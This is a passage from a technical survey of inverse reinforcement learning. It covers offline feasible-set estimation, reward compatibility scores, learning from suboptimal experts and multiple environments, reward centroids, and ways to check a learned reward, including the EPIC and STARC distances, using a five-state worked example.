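Often a learner can't query the expert or the environment. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli study this case in *Offline Inverse RL* (2024). Their learner knows an optimal expert's policy only from a fixed set of sampled trajectories. It also has a second set of trajectories from another policy, which takes at least the expert's actions and possibly others.

Like Kim and colleagues, they use a relaxed feasible set that ignores what the expert would do in states it never reaches, such as C in the five-state example. The learner still needs to know where untried actions lead, and it cannot learn this from more recordings of the same two policies, however many it gets.

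Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets of rewards, one contained in the true set and one containing it. The inner set has the rewards that are consistent with the expert's behavior wherever the untried actions lead, while the outer set has those that are consistent with it for at least one possibility of where those actions lead. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter pair of sets can be learned from the same data.

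Suppose the learner in the example has only the optimal expert's recordings, which run A, B, B, B and so on. Going right at A might also lead to B, and the two actions would then be equally good, so every reward of the form $R(s)$ is in the outer set. But going right might instead lead to the best state, so the inner set contains only rewards under which no state is better than B.

The inner set contains the true reward, but also a constant reward and the altered reward with 0.8 in E. A reward of 1 in B, 1.2 in D and −5 in C, with 0 elsewhere, fits the expert in the real environment, because the penalty in C makes the route to D unattractive. The learner must still leave this reward out of the inner set, because its data don't rule out that going right leads straight to D. If the second policy tries every action in every state, the inner set grows and the outer set shrinks until both match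 the true set.

The expert's trajectories need to include each state on its routes at least once, so the number needed does not depend on $\epsilon$. If the rarest of these states appears in 1% of trajectories, about 300 are enough to include it with probability 95%. The second dataset must be large enough to estimate the dynamics accurately, and its size grows with $1/\epsilon^2$.

Because the estimated dynamics contain errors, the estimated inner set might include a reward that does not belong in it. The PIRLO algorithm prevents this with high probability by considering every version of the dynamics that is consistent with the data, but this requires more data. A user can then test whether a candidate reward belongs to either set in time proportional to $HS^2A$. With high probability, any reward that passes the test for the inner set makes the expert exactly optimal, even if the estimate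 of the set is crude.

### Grading rewards by how well they fit

The feasible set rejects a reward that makes one of the expert's 1,000 choices wrong just as firmly as one that makes 999 of them wrong. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, replace this yes-or-no test with a score:

$$\bar{\mathcal C}(r)=J^*(r)-J^{\pi_E}(r)$$

Here $J^*(r)$ is the most any policy can earn from the starting states under the reward $r$, and $J^{\pi_E}(r)$ is what the expert earns. The score is 0 for every reward in the relaxed feasible set, and higher scores mean a worse fit. For the expert who presses red in one state of the 1,000, a weight of 1 scores 0.002 and a weight of −1 scores 1.998. A learner that misses the exception misjudges the score for a weight of 1 by only 0.002, so sampling some of the states is enough.

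Their algorithm for this problem, CATY-IRL, takes a candidate reward and decides whether its score is below a threshold. It receives a fixed set of trajectories sampled from the expert's policy and uses them only to estimate $J^{\pi_E}(r)$. It explores the environment separately to learn the dynamics, then plans with the candidate reward to estimate $J^*(r)$.

When the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, the required number of expert trajectories is at most of the order

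$$\frac{H^3d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\epsilon$ is now the permitted error in the score. As in Abbeel and Ng's bound, the number of states plays no part. It also drops out of the exploration if the dynamics are linear in the features. Without that structure, assessing every possible reward takes on the order of $H^3SA(S+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ episodes, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. With only a few candidate rewards, the $S$ in the brackets disappears.

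The 2025 paper extends the method to experts who fall short of the optimum by an amount within a known range, and to learners that have only fixed recordings. For these learners, the score depends on where untried actions lead, so the method needs cautious versions of it, similar to the inner and outer sets. The amount of data needed is then roughly inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarest recorded state-action pair.

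Ranking rewards by this score can mislead, because halving a reward halves its score. In the example with the buttons, a weight of −0.001 scores 0.001998, slightly better than a weight of 1, even though it makes 999 of the expert's 1,000 choices wrong. A constant reward scores a perfect 0. Candidate rewards should therefore be on the same scale before their scores are compared, and even then a good score does not show that a reward explains the expert's choices.

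### Fast rates for a randomising expert

Trajectories from a soft-optimal expert contain more information, and one can ask how quickly the fitted reward improves as more of them are collected. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses the maximum entropy objective for rewards that are weighted sums of features. It assumes that the learner has $n$ sampled expert trajectories and access to the environment.

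In earlier guarantees for IRL, the error bound shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories, so halving the bound took four times as many trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of $1/n$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the expert's trajectories and the learner's. If no reward in the class reproduces the expert exactly, the guarantee applies to how far the learner's divergence exceeds the lowest that any reward in the class can achieve. The states can be continuous, and the expert does not have to visit all of them.

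Fitting a policy by maximum likelihood and taking the logarithm of its probabilities as the reward is equivalent to maximising the maximum entropy objective over all rewards of that form. Counting actions and then applying the closed form with $\nu=0$ therefore gives the same answer as maximum entropy IRL with an equally flexible reward, so estimating the policy first does not change how much data is required. A learner needs less data if the reward is restricted, for example to a few features, because the estimate at C then also uses choices made elsewhere.

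The squared error in the reward weights also falls as $1/n$, and when the dynamics are deterministic and some reward in the class fits the expert, no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. This error measures each difference in the weights by how much it would affect the expert's observed behaviour, so a difference that leaves behaviour the same, such as a constant added to every reward, adds nothing to the error.

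Errors in estimating preferences in rarely visited states add little to the weighted measure. In the five-state example, the expert reaches C only a tenth of the time, so, ignoring discounting, a squared error in the log-odds between D and E has a weight of $0.1\times0.75\times0.25$, or about 0.019. After 100 trajectories, the typical squared error in those log-odds is about 0.53, which is large enough that the learner is still unsure whether the expert prefers D to E. The weighted value of that error is only 0.01, exactly $1/n$.

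## Choosing among the rewards that fit, and checking the choice

More data makes a fitted reward more accurate, but it rarely leaves only one reward that fits, so the user still has to choose. The methods described so far choose by comparing the expert with other actions, with policies from a planner, or with every path a soft-optimal agent might take. A user can also bring in information that the expert's recorded behaviour does not contain. There are four main ways to do this, apart from assumptions about the form of the reward, and each needs a different extra input:

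| Way of choosing | Extra input | Can a constant reward still pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the expert with a worse baseline policy | The baseline's behaviour, and a reason to believe it is worse | No, unless the baseline earns the same as the expert under every reward |
| Add experts of lower skill | Their policies, and a limit on how much each one loses | Yes |
| Average the rewards that fit | None, but the user decides which rewards to average over | No, if the expert prefers some actions to others |
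| Watch the expert in several environments | The expert's behaviour and the dynamics in each environment | Yes |

### A worse baseline policy

Kim and colleagues work with several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. For each one, the user states an upper limit on how far its return falls short of the best possible. A reward fits if every demonstrator stays within its limit. Among the rewards that fit, the method picks

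$$\hat r\in\arg\max_r\ r\cdot(\bar d_E-d_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\bar d_E$ is the demonstrators' average occupancy measure and $d_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline's. Rewards are never negative and sum to 1. A constant reward makes the difference zero, so it scores lower than any reward that gives the demonstrators more than the baseline. If no natural baseline exists, Kim and colleagues suggest a policy that picks actions at random.

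In the five-state example, the optimal expert spends 90% of its discounted time in B, while a random policy spends 45% there. This is the largest difference for any state, so the program puts the whole reward on B. That reward explains why the expert goes left at A, but it leaves D and E tied. Recordings that start at C do not break this tie. If half the trajectories start there, the difference is 0.225 for B and 0.124 for D, so the program still puts the whole reward on B.

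To discourage such sparse rewards, Kim and colleagues propose also requiring every action that no demonstrator took to be worse than the best available choice by at least a set margin. With recordings from both A and C, going to D must then be strictly better than going to E.

The method depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A baseline that goes left at A and would go from C to E has the same occupancy measure as the expert when both start at A. The difference in their expected returns is then zero under every reward, so the solver may output a constant reward.

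If half the trajectories start at C, this baseline differs from the expert only in the choice between D and E. The program therefore raises the reward in D as far as the expert's choice at A allows. It ends with about 0.53 in D and 0.47 in B, which makes going right at A as good as going left. The preference for B over D has disappeared because the baseline makes the same choice at A as the expert.

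A baseline that performs better than the demonstrators causes a worse error. Suppose ten people each press one of two buttons. One person presses the better button 95% of the time, with a stated limit of 0.05, and the other nine always press the worse one, with a limit of 1. A random baseline presses the better button half the time, which is more often than the group does on average. The program then gives the worse button the higher reward. The first person's limit keeps the difference in reward to about 0.05, but an agent that plans with this reward still presses the worse button every time.

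The limits still help. Kim and colleagues use a similar case to show that maximum entropy IRL, which pools everyone's choices, can favour the worse button by almost the largest possible margin if enough people press it.

### Tests of the baseline method

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that each move the agent from an entrance to a distant exit. In one test, each demonstrator knew a single portal and otherwise took the best route without portals. Adding demonstrators therefore covered more portals without making any one demonstrator more skilled. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps.

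The score was how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best return under the learned reward, so lower is better. It fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For maximum entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. With 20 demonstrators, 19 ignore any given portal, so a likelihood fitted to the pooled data mostly reflects those 19. The limits instead require a single reward under which all 20 demonstrators are close to optimal.

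In another test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. The score fell from 0.428 to 0.002, while the score for maximum entropy IRL fell from 0.594 to 0.330.

A constant reward would get a perfect score of 0 here, because every policy would earn the same and the optimal policy could not fall short. The score is informative only alongside evidence that the reward separates good policies from bad ones. Kim and colleagues do not name the baseline policy for this test or compare different baselines, so the results do not show how much a poor baseline would hurt.

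Their second experiment used a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic questions that take one to five tool calls, such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote a placeholder in place of the other four. The baseline always wrote the placeholder. After training, the researchers checked how often the model scored the correct response above one with a single wrong tool name.

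The average win rate was 0.702, against 0.323 for maximum entropy IRL, and it rose from 0.637 to 0.752 with more demonstrators. Kim and colleagues say a constant reward would score 0.5, which assumes that ties count as half a win. Their formula counts only strict wins, so a constant reward would score 0. However ties are counted, a method that rarely produces them and scores 0.323 ranks the wrong response first most of the time.

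The task suited the baseline method because the baseline responses, like the wrong responses in the test, differed from the correct ones only in the tool names. Maximum entropy IRL did not receive the baseline responses. The model also learned advantages (how much worse each action is than the best one) instead of a separate reward. Nobody trained a policy on the result, so the test shows that the scores rank responses but not that an agent trained on them would solve the problems.

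Users often don't know the limits they must supply as input. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while watching performance on held-out data. Limits that are too tight can exclude the true reward.

### Experts of known lower skill

Observing weaker experts as well as an optimal one can show how bad other actions are, in addition to which action is best. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the example of a racing team that can watch professionals, test drivers and beginners. Their learner has the policies of an optimal expert and some weaker ones. For each weaker expert $i$, it also has a number $\xi_i$, the most value that this expert loses in any state compared with the optimal one.

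Suppose a second expert in the five-state example goes left at A but would go from C to E, and we know that it never loses more than 6. From C it loses 9 times the difference between the rewards in D and E, so

$$9(R_D-R_E)\ \le\ 6$$

and D's reward can exceed E's by at most about 0.67. A reward of 1 in B and D and 0 elsewhere fits the optimal expert, but this condition excludes it.

Poiani and colleagues prove that this is how weaker experts help in general. Each weaker expert limits how bad an action can be when that expert takes it and the optimal expert does not. The limit is stricter in states the weaker expert visits often. An expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds nothing, and neither does one whose limit is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, which no loss can exceed when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

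A constant reward always satisfies these conditions, because no demonstrator loses anything under it. To exclude it, the user also needs a lower limit on loss. Kim and colleagues show how to add one when one demonstrator is known to outperform another by at least a certain amount. If we know that the second expert loses at least 3 from C, D's reward must exceed E's by at least 1/3. These comparisons add up, so if one demonstrator beats another by 2, who beats a third by 3, the values of the best and worst policies must differ by at least 5 under any reward that fits.

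Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set of rewards takes at least as many samples as estimating the set for the optimal expert alone. It can take many more if the weaker experts randomise, because the number can grow in inverse proportion to the smallest probability with which they take an action. Sampling every state and action equally often is close to the best possible strategy if the weaker experts are nearly optimal, which is also when they exclude the most rewards. Poiani and colleagues leave practical algorithms to future work.

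### The average of the rewards that fit

If no further information is available, the user can choose the policy that loses least on average over all the rewards that fit. Return is linear in the reward, so the user can find this policy by optimizing for the average reward alone. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call this average the centroid. They prefer it to picking an arbitrary reward that fits, which may transfer badly, and to guarding against the worst one, which can be overly cautious and hard to compute.

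The average depends on which rewards go into it. Bayesian IRL often starts with rewards drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which can favor some policies before anyone has observed the expert. In the five-state example, going left at A is optimal only 35% of the time, because going right lets the agent choose the better of D and E. Each of the two policies that go right is therefore optimal with probability 32.5%, and each of the two that go left with probability 17.5%.

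Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by limiting the values and advantages that a reward produces instead of the reward itself. Every policy of the relevant kind then has the same volume of rewards. The centroid has a simple formula for each model of the expert, up to scaling and adding a constant:

- For an optimal expert, it is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there.
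- For a soft-optimal expert, it is $\log\pi(a|s)$, the closed-form reward with $\nu=0$.
- For the expert that Bayesian IRL assumes, it is $\log\pi(a|s)$ minus the logarithm of the largest action probability in that state.

The learner can estimate these rewards from trajectories alone, without the dynamics or a planner. For an optimal expert, one recorded visit to every state on the expert's routes is enough to get the exact centroid. In states with no recorded visits, the algorithm gives every action the same reward.

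If the assumed model of the expert is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the expert's true reward. But all three formulas encode only which actions the expert prefers. Averaging cancels whatever the behaviour leaves undetermined, including which states the expert values.

### The same expert in several environments

Watching the expert in other environments adds evidence about those values. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can set the dynamics freely and observe an optimal expert's full policy each time. The experimenter starts by pairing the states and letting the expert, in each state, either stay or move to the other state in the pair. The expert's choice shows which of the two it prefers. Each environment halves the list of candidates for the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst one.

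The experimenter then offers a choice in every remaining state between staying there for good and a gamble between the best and worst states. In the five-state example, the expert would choose a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of E over D, so D's reward is below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. By changing the odds after each answer, the experimenter halves the range of possible rewards for all these states at once. Finding five rewards to within 0.01 takes about 13 environments: three to find the best state, three to find the worst and seven for the gambles. The number of environments grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error.

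Few experimenters have this much control. For those who must choose from a fixed collection of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment guaranteed to exclude the largest volume of rewards, whatever the expert does. They prove that this rule excludes almost as much as the best possible strategy while using only a logarithmic factor more environments.

They tested the greedy rule on a simulated expert in a 10 by 10 grid, where the experimenter could build walls to make mazes. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The error was the largest difference between the true and estimated reward in any square. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best of many combinations of maze and penalty $\lambda$. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two rules that chose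 mazes at random. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

An error of 0.97 is almost as large as a reward of 1, but with an error of 0.27 a square with that reward can still be distinguished from an empty one. Choosing the mazes well therefore makes an important difference here. But the simulated expert was always optimal and kept the same reward in every maze. A person's goals may change with the surroundings, and then there may be no single reward that fits all the observations.

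A constant reward is consistent with every experiment, so even this approach needs a margin or another rule to exclude it. Amin and Singh used a version of Ng and Russell's linear program that takes the smallest margin in each state over all environments. With a penalty of about 1 or more, the program began to return a reward of zero everywhere.

### Check the spread and the margins

However the user chooses a reward, some checks need a planner or new data, so it makes sense to start with the easiest one, which is to look for a degenerate reward. One way is to subtract the lowest reward value from the highest. If the result is close to zero compared with the range the method allowed, the reward is nearly constant.

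The problem can occur even when the rewards span a wide range. For example, a reward could be 0 everywhere except for 0.9 for moving from A to C and -1 for leaving C. These rewards span 1.9, but the two nonzero values cancel after discounting, so every policy still earns 0 from A. This is a constant reward with potential shaping. A better measure is therefore the difference in return between the best and worst policies, which Kim and colleagues use when they analyse comparisons between demonstrators. The user can find the worst policy by running the planner on the negated reward.

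The next step is to compare the expert with a random policy, the baseline if there is one, and policies with a known fault. Dividing each margin by the difference in value between the best and worst policies makes margins comparable between rewards. In the five-state example, the expert beats a random policy by 39% of that difference under the true reward. Under a reward on B alone, it does so by 50%, although this reward cannot explain the choice at C. A learner with the full policy should therefore also check the margin in each state. For the reward on B alone, the margin at C is zero.

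If a margin is negative, an alternative scores higher than the expert under the reward. If it is close to zero, the reward does not explain the expert's choice, and small errors in the dynamics could change the margin's sign. With trajectories, the user can estimate margins from recorded returns and should check whether the margins exceed the sampling error.

A large margin is no evidence that the reward is the true one, since methods that maximise the margin produce large ones regardless.

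### Plan with the reward and compare the result with the expert

A reward can beat every alternative on the user's list and still make some other policy better than the expert. Planning finds that policy. The user should start the planned policy where the expert started, and compare both how the two behave and how much they earn under the learned reward:

| Planned policy's return compared with the expert's | Behaviour | Likely explanation |
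|---|---|---|
| Lower | Different | The planner did not find the best policy |
| Clearly higher | Different | The reward does not explain the expert |
| About the same | Different | The reward leaves a tie, or a very small margin |
| About the same | Similar | The reward passes this check |

Comparing the planner's return with the expert's under the learned reward shows whether a poor result comes from the reward or the planner. If the planner earns less than the expert, the planner needs improving before the reward can be judged. Kim and colleagues avoided planning in their language-model test because the extra training stage can make the result harder to interpret, and because returns depend on the scale of the reward. Dividing by the difference between the returns of the best and worst policies corrects for the scale.

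Comparing behaviour is also necessary. In the example with two buttons, the planned agent earns only about 0.05 more than the careful person, but it always presses the opposite button. The easiest way to find ties is to run the planner several times with different random seeds. With a constant reward, each run may give a different policy. With a reward on B alone, runs from A agree, but runs from C can end in either D or E.

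If the expert is soft-optimal, the planner should include the entropy bonus at the expert's temperature. Otherwise it returns a deterministic policy, and comparing that policy with the expert's doesn't help check the reward.

A reward for copying the expert's actions passes this check. So does the reward with 0.8 in E, as long as every trajectory starts at A. In tasks where episodes end early, even a constant positive reward can produce an agent that looks competent, as in the Hopper experiment. Passing shows only that the reward can produce the behaviour in this environment, which a policy copied directly from the expert could also do.

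### Change the dynamics and plan again

The closed-road test revealed rewards that ranked D below E. Changing where an action leads reveals rewards attached to the action instead of its result. Suppose going left at A now leads to E. An agent with the true reward goes right and then to D, and earns 4.05.

The centroid for the optimal expert's full policy gives a reward of 1 for going left at A or from C to D, and 0 for going right at A or from C to E. Staying in B, D or E also earns 1, since the expert has no other action there. Going left and then staying in E now earns 10, while going right and then to D earns 9, so the agent goes left, as the expert used to, and ends up in the state the expert likes least.

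Lazzati and Metelli tried a similar change on a 10 by 10 grid by reversing all four direction buttons, so that "left" moved the agent right. They planned with the centroid and compared the resulting policy with one that reproduced the expert's old frequencies of states and actions as closely as the new grid allowed. The two policies were quite similar, and they describe both as replaying the expert's actions. Replaying may be what a user wants if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but it is a fault if the expert was trying to reach a destination. The old environment could not have revealed this fault.

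This check works best when the changed environment separates rewards that the user cannot otherwise tell apart. To find such an environment, the user can collect several rewards that fit, for instance from different penalties or different first rivals, and look for a change that makes them lead to different policies. This is a small version of Amin and Singh's greedy rule. A few recordings of the expert in that environment then exclude at least one of the rewards. Without new recordings, the user can only judge whether the planned behaviour is plausible.

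Each change tests only the comparisons it forces the agent to make. A reward of 0.8 in D passes both the closed-road test and the test in which left leads to E, because D is still better than E. It fails only when the agent has to choose between D and a gamble on B.

### Compare it with a reference reward

A user who knows the true reward, as in a simulation, can measure the error directly. Otherwise, the user can compare the learned reward with a handwritten one, or compare two rewards learned from separate halves of the recordings. Subtracting one reward from another is misleading, because shifts, scaling and shaping change the numbers without changing the best policy. Amin and Singh's standard version of a reward, which runs from 0 to 1, removes the effects of shifts and scaling but not shaping.

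EPIC, from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, removes all three. It first replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn at random from distributions the user chooses. Any potential added to $R$ cancels in this expression, apart from a constant. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which removes the constant and the scale. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, so it is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

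*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of distances between rewards, computed using the environment's dynamics. One version replaces each reward with the advantage it gives every action under a fixed policy, scales the results to the same length, and measures how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances give both an upper and a lower bound on an agent's worst-case loss from using one reward in place of the other.

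The table compares several rewards with the true reward in the five-state example. EPIC weights all transitions between the five states equally, including impossible ones. The STARC version uses a random policy, and halving its distance gives it the same 0-to-1 range as EPIC. The reward in A is 0 in the four middle rows.

| Reward | EPIC distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with potential shaping | 0 | 0 |
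| 1 in B, 0.8 in D | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 1 in B | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 1 in B, −1 in E | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 1 in B, 0.5 in D, 0.8 in E | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Constant | undefined | 0.50 |

EPIC is undefined for a constant reward because the adjusted reward is 0 everywhere, so its correlation with another reward can't be computed. This is one reason to check the spread first. The reward with 0.8 in E fits the trajectory A, B, B, B perfectly, but under STARC it is further from the true reward than a constant reward is.

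The two distances differ most for the reward of 1 in B and −1 in E, which Ng and Russell's program returns for a moderate penalty. This reward is almost equivalent to the true reward for an agent in this environment, so the STARC distance is close to zero. EPIC also counts moves that never happen here, such as going from B back to A, and the two rewards differ on those moves. A user who will keep the same environment should rely more on STARC.

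A reward can have a low distance from the reference and still contain a serious error. The reward on B alone has a fairly low distance on both measures, yet it gives no reason to choose D over E. If the reference is also a learned reward, a low distance shows only that the two rewards agree, and two runs of the same method can make the same mistake.

A STARC distance of zero also does not guarantee that a reward will still work when the dynamics change. The earlier shaped version of the true reward penalises only going right at A and going from C to E. If the user stores its values by state and action, the STARC distance from the true reward is zero in the original environment. But once left leads to E, an agent with this reward still goes left. EPIC would give a distance above zero, because it also compares the rewards on moves that the original dynamics rule out.
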